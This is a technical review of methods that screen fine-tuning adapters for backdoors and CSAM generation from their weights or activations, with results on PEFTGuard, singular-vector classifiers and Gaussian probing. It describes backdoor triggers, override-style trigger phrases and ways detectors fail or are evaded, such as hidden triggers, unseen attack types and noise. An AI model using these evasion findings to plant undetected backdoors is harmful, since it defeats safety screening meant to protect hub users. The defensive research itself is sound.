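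The CLIP experiment comes closest to testing general behaviour, because some of its prompts, such as those about volcanoes and toy cars, are unrelated to celebrities. But it averages the responses to 33 prompts into a single score, and uses those same prompts to label the classifier's training data. A more direct test would train a classifier on many adapters' responses to one set of prompts, then check its predictions for individual prompts of a different kind. Backdoors would be the hardest case, because an adapter's responses to ordinary prompts reveal little about its response to the trigger.

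## Screening image adapters for illegal content without generating images

Generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in many countries, even as a test, so a hub has to judge a suspicious image adapter without seeing its output. Two research groups published methods for this in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used one vector per layer to identify almost perfectly what harmless adapters had been trained on. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested adapters known to have been made to generate CSAM. Their classifiers did poorly when given the weights and much better when given the model's internal activations.

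### Legal limits and unreliable descriptions

In Britain, possessing such an adapter will soon be an offence too. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted for creating these images, and the maximum sentence is five years. These provisions were not yet in force in late August 2026. A host that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. The Act does not specify how confident a classifier must be for the host to count as knowing.

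Anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime has a defence. Ministers can also permit organisations to possess these models for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI expects only a small number of organisations to receive this permission. Most researchers will therefore have no harmful adapters to train a classifier on.

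Adapters' descriptions are a poor basis for screening. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, a fifth of adapters had detailed training records, and another 45 per cent were made with software that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Even the detailed records rarely reveal a hidden purpose. Only 22 of the 13,224 adapters with such records combined a rare trigger word with regularisation, which uses extra innocuous images in training to keep the adapter's ordinary output unremarkable.

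### The direction an adapter adds

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the image. Africa and colleagues take the leading left singular vector, $u_1$, of each update an adapter makes to these layers, and join the vectors together. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they use 16 value matrices, which give 12,480 numbers per adapter. They then make the signs consistent and use a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the adapter's subject.

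They motivate the choice with a model in which the update has a single direction:

$$\Delta W=\gamma wa^\top,\qquad \Delta Wx=\gamma(a^\top x)\,w.$$

Here $a$ is the cue that the adapter responds to, $w$ is what it adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. The more the input $x$ resembles the cue, the more of $w$ the adapter adds. We can rewrite the update as

$$\Delta W=\big(|\gamma|\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\big)\left(\pm\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)\left(\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\right)^{\!\top},$$

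which is already a singular value decomposition. The left singular vector is $w$, scaled to length one, and its sign is arbitrary.

Take $\gamma=1$, $w=(0,2)$ and $a=(3,4)$. Then

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\6&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular value 10, left vector $(0,1)$ and right vector $(0.6,0.8)$. Doubling $\gamma$ changes the singular value to 20 and leaves both vectors alone. Changing the cue to $(4,-3)$ changes the right vector to $(0.8,-0.6)$, but the left vector is still $(0,1)$. If the model holds, an uploader who picks a different trigger word or strength does not change $u_1$.

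The way LoRA training starts is another reason to prefer the left vector. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at a random matrix $A_0$. Suppose the training images push the full matrix in the direction $wa^\top$. After one step on $B$ with learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$B_1A_0=-\eta\,w\,(A_0^\top A_0a)^\top.$$

The output direction is still exactly $w$, but the cue is now $A_0^\top A_0a$, which depends on the random initialization. Two adapters with the same subject should therefore have more similar left vectors than right vectors. Africa and colleagues found that classifying with the left vectors gave an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for the right vectors, and that using both was no better than using the left alone.

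Real updates have more than one direction. If $\Delta W=\tau uv^\top+R$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and the remainder $R$ has largest singular value $\rho<\tau$, the angle $\theta$ between the leading left vector and $u$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\rho}{\tau-\rho}.$$

The angle is at most about 14 degrees when $\rho$ is a fifth of $\tau$, but when $\rho$ reaches half of $\tau$, the bound is 1 and no longer limits the angle. The single vector therefore best suits adapters that learned one thing, as every adapter in the main benchmark did.

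### Results on harmless adapters

Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven kinds of subject. Of these, 300 were for faces grouped by apparent age and 300 were for biological genera. The rest covered birds, scenes, objects, textures and land seen from above. The researchers used synthetic faces for the age adapters to avoid images of real people. The average AUC for distinguishing each subject from the other six was 0.976. Within the age group, the AUC for separating adult, youth and child faces was 0.993.

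The comparison with other inputs from the same layers shows how much of the result depends on direction.

| Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter | AUC over seven subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading left singular vectors | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading left singular vector ($u_1$) | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per matrix | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of each row of the update | 12,480 | 0.872 |
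| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 16 | 0.850 |

The row averages fit the one-direction model. Averaging each row of $\gamma wa^\top$ gives $w$ multiplied by $\gamma$ and by the mean of the entries of $a$, so the result is small if the positive and negative entries of $a$ nearly cancel.

The results for the singular values are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that direction, not magnitude, identifies the subject. Singular values contain no information about direction, yet a classifier trained on them scores almost as well as one trained on $u_1$, with about a hundredth as many input numbers. So the seven subjects' updates must differ in how strong or how varied they are. Each subject also had its own dataset, so the classifier could be recognising properties of the dataset, such as how much its images vary.

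To check this, Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on adapters from one source of bird pictures and tested it on adapters from another. The AUC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the detector trained on both sources. The vectors therefore carry information about birds in general, but the seven-subject score partly reflects differences between the datasets. The age result is stronger evidence, because all the faces came from one dataset.

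Training settings do not explain the results either. Predicting the settings from $u_1$ gave an AUC of 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser, all close to chance. Random captions did not worsen the results. But the settings varied little. Ranks ranged from 8 to 32, learning rates differed by at most a factor of four, and the two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, are similar.

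The method needs few examples. Its AUC was about 0.87 with three training adapters per subject and levelled off near 0.97 with 80. Results were similar on two newer image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, each with its own detector.

### Age as a stand-in for illegal content

A safety team can legally train adapters on ordinary faces, so Africa and colleagues propose training a detector on such adapters to predict apparent age, then using it to screen uploads. The detector should not give any age group a high probability when an adapter has nothing to do with age. Across 627 adapters for harmless subjects, the age group it rated most likely received an average probability of 0.367, slightly above the one in three expected from guessing. No adapter received a probability above 0.7, but with a sample of this size the true rate of such errors could still be up to about 0.5 per cent, even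 for adapters made in the same laboratory.

The detector's predictions were just as uncertain for 100 adapters trained on people without age labels. The paper treats this as a success because the detector does not react to every face. But if most of these people looked like adults, a detector that can infer age from the weights should have confidently classified them as adults. Unless each adapter mixed people of different ages, the result suggests that the detector may not recognise age in faces from a new source, which would be a serious weakness in a screening tool.

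The researchers also trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces and passed one half when that share was about 55 per cent. However, every mixture lies between two classes that the detector was trained on. CSAM adapters lie outside that range because they combine children with sexual content, which appears nowhere in the training data.

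A detector for child faces would also flag adapters made for family portraits or children's book illustrations. To separate these from illegal adapters, a hub would need a second signal for sexual content, and both signals would have to remain detectable when one adapter learns the two concepts together. Africa and colleagues did not test such combinations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studies whether removing children from training images prevents misuse. It uses a closer and harmless proxy for the forbidden combination, a child wearing glasses.

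Screening without labelled examples is not a promising alternative. A detector that looked for unusual adapters had an AUC of 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes when those subjects were new to it, but only 0.49, about chance, for age. A classifier can apparently pick out face adapters only if it has been trained on labelled examples.

### Hidden triggers, noise and reduced precision

An uploader could hide the subject behind a trigger word. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that learned an age group only in connection with a rare trigger, with innocuous images as regularisation, and 60 that learned it openly. Among the open adapters, $u_1$ separated the three age groups perfectly. Among the hidden ones, the average AUC fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for child faces and 0.68 for youths. Africa and colleagues compare the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, the accuracy of guessing among three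 classes. Chance for AUC is 0.5, so the margin over chance is smaller than their comparison suggests.

The researchers report the two groups separately, which suggests that the classifier for the hidden adapters had also trained on hidden adapters. If so, the result shows that the weights still contain the information, but not that a detector trained on open adapters would find it. The classifier could also tell hidden adapters from open ones perfectly, possibly because only the hidden adapters used regularisation images.

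In another test, the researchers mixed faces into the training images of an otherwise unrelated adapter. When faces made up 5 to 10 per cent of the images, the AUC for separating these adapters from unmixed ones was between 0.80 and 0.88, and at 50 per cent it was 1.00.

Changing the numbers in the file had little effect on age detection.

| Change to the adapter | AUC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
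| Multiplying the update by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Giving all updates the same norm | 0.992 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision | 0.992 |
| 4-bit precision | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

The second and third rows follow from $u_1$ having length one whatever the size of the update. The resistance to noise is less obvious. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 update has a single direction and entries of typical size $s$. Its singular value is $1{,}000s$. Independent noise with entries of the same size spreads over all directions, so its largest singular value is only about $(\sqrt{1{,}000}+\sqrt{1{,}000})s\approx 63s$. By the bound above, noise added directly to this update would turn the leading vector by at most about 4 degrees.

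An uploader might make these changes without studying the detector. Africa and colleagues found two other evasion techniques to be "moderately effective" and withheld the details, so the table is not a complete account of the detector's robustness.

### Gaussian probing and confirmed harmful adapters

With Gaussian probing, Suriyakumar and colleagues classify the adapted model's average response to random noise instead of the adapter's weights. These image generators turn noise into an image over many small steps, and the researchers record the activations of one or more internal layers at each step. With $m$ noise samples $\nu_j$, $T$ steps and activations $H^{(t)}$ at step $t$, the adapter's representation is the average

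$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

For a small update, the change in activations is approximately linear:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu)-H^{(t)}(0;\nu)\approx J_t\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ lists all the weight changes and $J_t$ contains the sensitivity of each activation to each weight. The base model determines $J_t$, so a large change to a weight that hardly affects the computation counts for little. The price is computation. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, each adapter requires 15,360 passes through the network, while $u_1$ requires none.

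The researchers tested the method on 18 confirmed CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorised organisations held these adapters, and the researchers did not handle the underlying images. For comparison, they collected around 1,000 harmless and adult sexual adapters from CivitAI. Their weight-only baseline compressed each layer to 256 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between adapters. Its AUC for separating CSAM adapters from the others ranged from 0.68 to 0.87.

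Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter on all three base models. It wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of harmless adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2 per cent on FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing constraints limited it to four noise samples. It also flagged 1.9 per cent of adult sexual adapters on FLUX.1-dev, though some of those flagged may have been trained on illegal images.

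Zewe describes this as 100 per cent accuracy in the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. That figure is only the share of CSAM adapters caught, and the samples are small. When 18 out of 18 are caught, the miss rate for similar adapters could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the samples of 34 and 74, also all caught, the limits are about 8 and 4 per cent. Suriyakumar and colleagues are more careful and do not claim near-perfect detection in deployment.

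The results are also uncertain because all the comparison adapters came from CivitAI, while the CSAM adapters may have come from elsewhere. If a few makers produced most of the CSAM adapters, a classifier could be recognising those makers' habits rather than the illegal content. The researchers withhold the CSAM adapters' origins to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but it means readers cannot rule this out.

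### Why the weights did worse on real cases

The weight-only baseline in the CSAM test uses a random projection, which, unlike $u_1$, keeps the size of an update as well as its direction. Size can be misleading. In a sample of about 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adult sexual adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for harmless ones, and twice the median learning rate. A classifier that used only the norm of each layer did about as well as one that used the projected weights.

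When the researchers gave every layer's update the same norm, the AUC of the projected weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUC of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. They describe the altered adapters as functionally unchanged, but rescaling an update changes how strongly it acts. Rescaling cannot affect $u_1$, which discards the norm, so the drop for projected weights is not direct evidence against $u_1$.

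Confirmed CSAM adapters were also harder to classify than adapters made for a controlled experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 harmless and 1,000 adult sexual adapters with random settings. Projected weights and Gaussian probing both scored almost perfectly on these under ordinary cross-validation, and the researchers regard these scores as a ceiling. With the same kind of weight input, scores fell to between 0.68 and 0.87 on confirmed CSAM adapters. The results for $u_1$ may be a ceiling too, since they all come from controlled collections.

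Sample size probably contributed, as the researchers believe, but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. $u_1$ reached an AUC of 0.87 on harmless adapters with only three examples per subject, and each base model had at least 18 CSAM adapters. A few dozen adapters may still be too few when their makers used different software, layers and training images.

Whether activations are better in general is less clear. In the controlled experiment, Suriyakumar and colleagues also left whole datasets out of training, and projected weights then did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models. They attribute this to the weights' sensitivity to dataset identity, because the weights could also be used to tell two harmless datasets apart. But recognising familiar datasets should not help with an unfamiliar one, unless the datasets within each class share some incidental feature. The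 weights may therefore contain more general information than the researchers suggest.

Africa and colleagues ran Gaussian probing on their own harmless adapters. It did worse than $u_1$ on age, with an AUC of 0.967 compared with 0.993, but better on the seven subjects, with 0.986 compared with 0.976. Combining the two raised the seven-subject AUC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each contains information that the other lacks. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) also proposes combining weight inspection with other signals that require no images, but leaves the experiments to future work.

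The two methods also differ in the parts of the model they cover. Some adapters change only the image generator's text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers before cross-attention uses it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding activations from the text encoder increased the share of adult sexual adapters they caught on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 28 percentage points. Africa and colleagues have not tested $u_1$ on the text encoder.

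### A direct comparison

Neither group has tested $u_1$ on confirmed CSAM adapters. An authorised organisation that holds such adapters could compute $u_1$ without running a model, then compare it with projected weights and Gaussian probing on the same training and test split. All adapters by one maker should be on the same side of the split, so that no classifier can succeed by recognising the maker. The comparison adapters should include harmless adapters trained on images of children and adapters trained on adult sexual content, since these are the most likely false alarms.

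Such a test should include two versions of the $u_1$ detector. The first would be trained on confirmed CSAM adapters, to find out whether the vector contains the necessary information. The second would be trained only on legal proxies, which is what most hubs could do. If only the first worked, the problem would be the proxies, and hubs would depend on authorised organisations to train their detectors.

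Researchers who are not authorised to handle illegal images could use harmless ones to partly test whether detectors trained on single concepts work on adapters that combine them. They could train one detector to recognise adapters trained on child faces and another to recognise adapters trained on glasses, then apply both to adapters trained on children wearing glasses. If the detectors failed on that combination, there would be little reason to trust a detector trained on age alone to flag adapters trained on illegal images.

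## Transfer to unseen attacks, adapter settings and base models

The near-perfect scores for backdoor detection come from adapters made in almost the same way as those in the detector's calibration set. Adapters uploaded to a hub will differ from that set in rank, fine-tuning method, type of trigger and often base model. Tests so far suggest that a change of rank is manageable, that a new type of trigger is a serious problem, and that no weight-only detector has yet passed a proper test on a new base model.

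A detector can fail on new adapters in two ways. In a threshold failure, it still scores backdoored adapters above clean ones, but the threshold is in the wrong place. In a ranking failure, the two groups' scores overlap or are reversed, so no threshold works well. AUC reveals only ranking failures, while accuracy reflects both, so a high AUC with low accuracy suggests a threshold failure. A hub can move the threshold using a few new adapters, but a ranking failure requires a new classifier.

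### Changing the rank

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters for Llama-2-7B from the Manchester United dataset. They then tested the classifier on adapters of eight other ranks, with 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters at each. Accuracy was between 98.7 and 100 per cent for ranks from 8 to 1,024, and 96 per cent at rank 2,048. The AUC never fell below 0.995.

This is encouraging, since most adapters on hubs have much lower ranks than 256. The backdoors at rank 8 were also weaker, with an attack success rate of 59 per cent compared with 93 per cent at rank 256, but PEFTGuard still recognised nearly all of them. However, the base model, dataset and trigger were the same as in training, so the test does not show how well PEFTGuard works when several things change at once.

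Lelle's detector fails completely when the rank changes. It flags an adapter if the sizes of its updates vary too much across the model. The threshold, $1.052 \times 10^{-4}$, comes from rank-16 adapters. Lelle trained three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Flagged at 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775 to 0.813 | 0.829 to 0.855 | None |
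| 16 | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 | All backdoored, no clean |
| 32 | 1.255 to 1.281 | 1.304 to 1.343 | All |

The detector misses every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean adapter at rank 32. Yet the AUC is 1.000 at each rank, because backdoored adapters always have higher values of the statistic than clean ones of the same rank. The fixed threshold causes all the errors, because halving or doubling the rank changes the statistic by more than 20 per cent, while poisoning changes it by about 4 per cent.

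The rank-8 and rank-32 results also strengthen the case for the statistic. Lelle had chosen it as the best of 19 on the rank-16 adapters, so its perfect score there was hard to trust. The choice was already fixed for the new ranks. At each one, all three backdoored adapters scored above all three clean ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

A hub can read an adapter's rank from the dimensions of $A$ and $B$ and keep a separate threshold for each rank. The learning rate and the number of training steps also affect the size of the updates, but they are harder to account for because the dimensions don't reveal them. Lelle kept both fixed throughout, so nobody knows how far they would move the statistic.

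PEFTGuard may perform better because it reads the whole update and can use patterns that do not depend on the update's overall size. The poisoning in its benchmark may also have a larger effect on the weights.

### Changing the fine-tuning method

Sun and colleagues also took the PEFTGuard classifier they had trained on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four LoRA variants. Its accuracy was at least 99 per cent on DoRA, on QLoRA, which compresses the base model to 4-bit precision during training, and on LoRA+, which trains $B$ with a higher learning rate than $A$. Its accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50 per cent, and its AUC was 0.000.

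An AUC of 0.000 is much stranger than one of 0.5 because it means that every clean AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order. With this reversed ranking, an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent is possible only if all the scores were on the same side of the threshold, so the classifier must have given every AdaLoRA adapter the same label. Moving the threshold in among the scores would have lowered the accuracy, to zero if it fell between the two groups.

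Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA produces a different backdoor pattern because it adjusts the rank during training. The low rank alone can't be the reason, because the AdaLoRA and LoRA+ adapters both had rank 8, and PEFTGuard classified the LoRA+ ones correctly. The AdaLoRA backdoors also rarely worked, but that doesn't explain the perfect reversal, because weak backdoors should produce similar scores for clean and backdoored adapters. Poisoning evidently changed the AdaLoRA weights consistently, in a direction that the classifier had learned to associate with clean adapters, but the experiment doesn't show why.

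Reversing the verdicts would fix this case, but a hub would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that, and it could use those to train a new classifier. A more practical precaution is to withhold a verdict when the calibration set has no adapters of the same type. AdaLoRA is easy to recognise in its original format because it stores each update as three matrices instead of two.

### Changing the trigger

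Testing on a new type of trigger is more important, since attackers choose their own triggers. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one attack at a time and tested it on the others, using the adapters for news stories. RIPPLES inserts a string, InsertSent inserts a sentence, and Syntactic and StyleBkd rewrite the text. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Trained on | RIPPLES | InsertSent | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
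|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100% (1.000) | 50.0% (0.670) | 50.0% (0.722) | 50.0% (0.662) |
| InsertSent | 54.3% (0.851) | 98.3% (0.996) | 54.3% (0.892) | 64.3% (0.965) |
| Syntactic | 56.7% (0.828) | 61.3% (0.845) | 99.3% (0.998) | 95.3% (0.986) |
| StyleBkd | 50.0% (0.795) | 50.0% (0.718) | 50.0% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

In 11 of the 12 tests on an unseen attack, accuracy was below 65 per cent. The exception was the classifier trained on Syntactic, which did well on StyleBkd. The classifier trained on StyleBkd had an accuracy of only 50 per cent on Syntactic, so the exception is not good evidence that the two attacks leave similar traces, although both rewrite the whole text.

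These errors are almost certainly missed backdoors. PADBench uses the same clean adapters for all four attacks, and each classifier made few or no mistakes on them in its own test. If a classifier passes all the clean adapters but scores 50 per cent on a balanced test, it must have missed every backdoored one. By the same reasoning, the classifier trained on InsertSent, which scored 64.3 per cent on StyleBkd, caught about 29 per cent of the backdoored StyleBkd adapters. The operators of a hub using one of these classifiers would see few false alarms and might wrongly conclude that the classifier was working.

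The AUCs show that much more of the signal survives in some tests than in others. As a rough guide, if the scores of the clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.965 would allow 90 per cent accuracy with the best threshold. The InsertSent classifier has this AUC on StyleBkd, so its failure there is mostly due to a poorly placed threshold. The RIPPLES classifier has an AUC of only 0.662 on StyleBkd, which would allow 62 per cent accuracy, so most of the signal is gone in that test.

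The threshold can be wrong for a new attack even when the clean adapters have not changed. Training places it somewhere between the scores of clean adapters and those of the known attack. Adapters with an unfamiliar backdoor may score higher than clean ones but still fall below the threshold, so the classifier labels them clean.

This suggests a remedy that needs no examples of the new attack. A hub could set the threshold from clean adapters alone, for instance at the level that 5 per cent of them exceed. On the bell-curve assumption, this would catch 82 per cent of backdoors at an AUC of 0.965 but only 15 per cent at 0.662. Sun and colleagues did not try this, and a hub would have to decide whether it could accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

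### Training on several attacks

Sun and colleagues instead changed how they trained the classifier. They trained it on three of the attacks at once and tested it on the fourth. They also added a contrastive loss, which pulls the classifier's internal representations of backdoored adapters together and pushes them away from those of clean ones. They then trained three classifiers on the same data and averaged their parameters into one.

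Accuracy on the attack left out of training rose to 90 per cent for RIPPLES, 91 for Syntactic, 93 for InsertSent and 95 for StyleBkd. Accuracy on the three attacks used in training was between 93 and 100 per cent, a little lower than for classifiers trained on only one attack.

To find out which change mattered, they repeated the Syntactic test with parts of the method removed.

| Attacks in training | Contrastive loss | Classifiers averaged | Accuracy | AUC |
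|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | Yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| All three | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

With StyleBkd and one other attack in training, the AUC was already about 0.97 but accuracy was below 60 per cent, so most of the later improvement came from scores that were better placed relative to the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.972 is enough for 91 per cent accuracy, so a single classifier with a better threshold might have done about as well as the average of three. It isn't clear why averaging the parameters should move the scores in the right direction, and a hub could not rely on this happening with other attacks.

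In the hardest test, shown in the first row of the table, the classifier was trained on RIPPLES and InsertSent, which add something to the text, and tested on Syntactic, which adds nothing. With the full method, its accuracy was 50 per cent. In the successful tests, the training set always included an attack of the same general kind (insertion or rewriting) as the new one. The figures of 90 to 95 per cent may therefore apply only to new variants of familiar attacks. However, a classifier trained on InsertSent alone had a higher AUC on Syntactic (0.892) than one trained on StyleBkd alone (0.849), even though StyleBkd and Syntactic are both rewriting attacks.

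The "unseen" attacks are also similar in other ways. All four poison 5 per cent of the same news dataset, use the same base model and rank, and make the model answer "World". A classifier could do well by recognising how the weights produce that answer, whatever the trigger. Sun and colleagues did not test the combined classifier on a backdoor with a different target or task. That test would be easy to run on PADBench's film-review adapters, which have the same four attacks but a different target.

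Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not test unseen triggers. Lelle trained adapters with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", but used them to study the attack and a detector that runs the model. The weight statistic has therefore been tested only on adapters with the original trigger.

### Refitting on a new base model

A detector transfers to a new base model if it works on that model's adapters without needing any labelled examples of them. None of the three backdoor detectors has done this successfully. Their results on several base models come from training a new detector for each one, so they are not evidence of transfer.

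PEFTGuard cannot take most adapters for a new base model as input, because its first layers expect a fixed number of matrices with fixed dimensions. Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their language models. They mention that they also shrank adapters from different models to a common size and trained one classifier on all of them. They say the results were strong but give no figures, and they leave testing on unfamiliar models to future work.

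The 20 statistics used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not have this problem, since they can be computed for matrices of any size. A detector trained on Llama adapters could therefore score a Qwen adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe their perfect results on Llama, Qwen and Gemma as cross-architecture validation, but they trained a separate detector for each model, fitting its scaling, coefficients and threshold to 500 labelled adapters for that model. The results are good evidence that the procedure works on several base models, but they do not show how well the Llama detector would work on a Qwen adapter.

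Other results in the paper suggest that it would do badly. The best single statistic is the top share for Qwen (average AUC 0.832), kurtosis for Llama (0.979) and entropy for Gemma (0.823). The researchers also note that the direction of a statistic can flip between models, so a value that suggests a backdoor on one model can suggest a clean adapter on another. They correct for this by counting an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8. Someone screening adapters for a new base model could not make that correction without labels, and a detector that relied on a flipped statistic could rank adapters backwards, as PEFTGuard did with AdaLoRA.

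Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also compared 2,104 adapters from all three families. They averaged each of the five kinds of statistic over an adapter's matrices, put the averages on a common scale and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of adapters, which is 1 when their lists of averages point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average similarity was 0.322 for pairs with the same base model and −0.154 for pairs with different ones. The base model therefore affects these statistics more than poisoning does.

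The negative similarity between families is less striking than it looks, because centring the data on a common average forces it to balance the positive similarity within them. More importantly, two adapters from different families were still somewhat more similar when both were clean or both were backdoored than when only one was backdoored, so the families may share a weak signal. Within each family, poisoning also moves the average adapter in a consistent way.

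A hub could try to use this by training a few clean adapters for a new base model and subtracting their average from every upload. That would work if poisoning moved the statistics in roughly the same direction on every base model. The comparison of pairs does not show whether it does, but one could use the data to test this simply by fitting a detector on two centred families and applying it to the third.

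### Lelle's statistic on larger and unrelated models

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model of the same family, and on Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the dataset, trigger, rank and training settings the same. The table gives the AUC of five of the 19 statistics. The first measures how much the typical entry size varies between an adapter's updates, and the next three average that size.

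| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size, all updates | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, feed-forward | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average size, attention | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy, feed-forward | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

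On Qwen 7B, none of the 19 statistics reached an AUC of 0.70. The best one flagged 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. The original threshold would also have failed to separate the two groups, because every 7B adapter, clean or backdoored, has a spread far below it.

The signal is weak because of random variation between training runs. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the spread by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters, but on the 7B model by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The random seed mattered more than whether the data were poisoned. For example, across nearly the whole range of poisoning, the adapters from one seed all had values between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of $10^{-5}$), and those from another all had values between 6.23 and 6.42.

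The comparison is a little unfair because some of the 7B adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples and hardly responded to the trigger. But the overlap also includes one of the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors all worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Its spread was 5.80, just above the lowest clean value of 5.78.

The 7B model was also easier to attack. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 85 per cent on the 7B model and 2 per cent on the 1.5B model. Lelle suggests that the 7B model needs smaller changes because its existing representations are closer to the task. If that is right, detectors based on the size of updates may get worse as base models improve, although a single 7B model is not enough to establish a trend.

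On Llama 1B, the spread of sizes did not separate the groups, but the average size did. This is better described as finding a new detector than as transfer, because Lelle needed labelled Llama adapters to discover which statistic worked. With three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 19 statistics, one or two might do so by luck. Four did, but three of those measure nearly the same thing. The average size is more believable than this calculation alone implies, because it had also nearly separated the adapters on Qwen 1.5B, but its margin on Llama was only 1.1 per cent.

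The two small models also learned different backdoors from the same poisoned examples, which used the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The Qwen 1.5B adapters responded to RFC references in general, whereas the Llama adapters responded mainly to the first word, "per". On the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, injections got past the filter 84 to 90 per cent of the time when the prefix began with the letters "per", and 6 to 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" also worked, apparently because the model splits "perfunctory" into pieces and the first is "per".

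Lelle's tentative explanation is that a narrow backdoor enlarges a few updates, which increases their spread, while a broad one enlarges them all, which increases their average. Six Llama adapters are too few to confirm this. If it is correct, the best statistic depends on what a particular model learns from a particular trigger, which nobody can yet predict.

### Measuring weights from a shared reference

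Two recent methods try to make weight classifiers less dependent on a single base model. Neither paper's main experiments include backdoors, so the results are evidence only about the general approach.

Shin and colleagues start from the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network all contain that network's weights, which say nothing about how the models differ. Their method, displacement probing, subtracts a reference before the classifier reads the weights:

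$$\widetilde{\Delta} = W - W_* .$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix of the fine-tuned model. The reference $W_*$ starts as the average of $W$ over the training models with the same origin, and training then adjusts it along with the classifier. A simpler version uses the pretrained matrix as the reference.

On one family of complete image classifiers, subtracting the pretrained weights raised the accuracy of identifying training classes from 91.1 to 96.8 per cent, and the learned reference raised it to 97.3 per cent. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size had almost no effect, so the gain comes from removing what the models have in common.

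Subtracting the base model's weights helps less with adapters, because $\Delta W$ is already the difference from the base model. There is also reason to doubt that subtraction alone would let a classifier transfer to new base models. Shin and colleagues propose that it brings models with different origins into a common frame, but the statistics of the adapters studied by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues still depended mostly on the base model, even though those adapters contained no pretrained weights.

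Shin and colleagues tested a single classifier on four families of image models. Each family had its own reference and its own learned probes (the vectors that the method passes through each matrix). All four shared the rest of the network, about 96 per cent of the parameters. Average accuracy was 87.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for four separate classifiers with 3.6 times as many parameters. Without subtracting the references, sharing reduced accuracy from 85.8 to 82.9 per cent.

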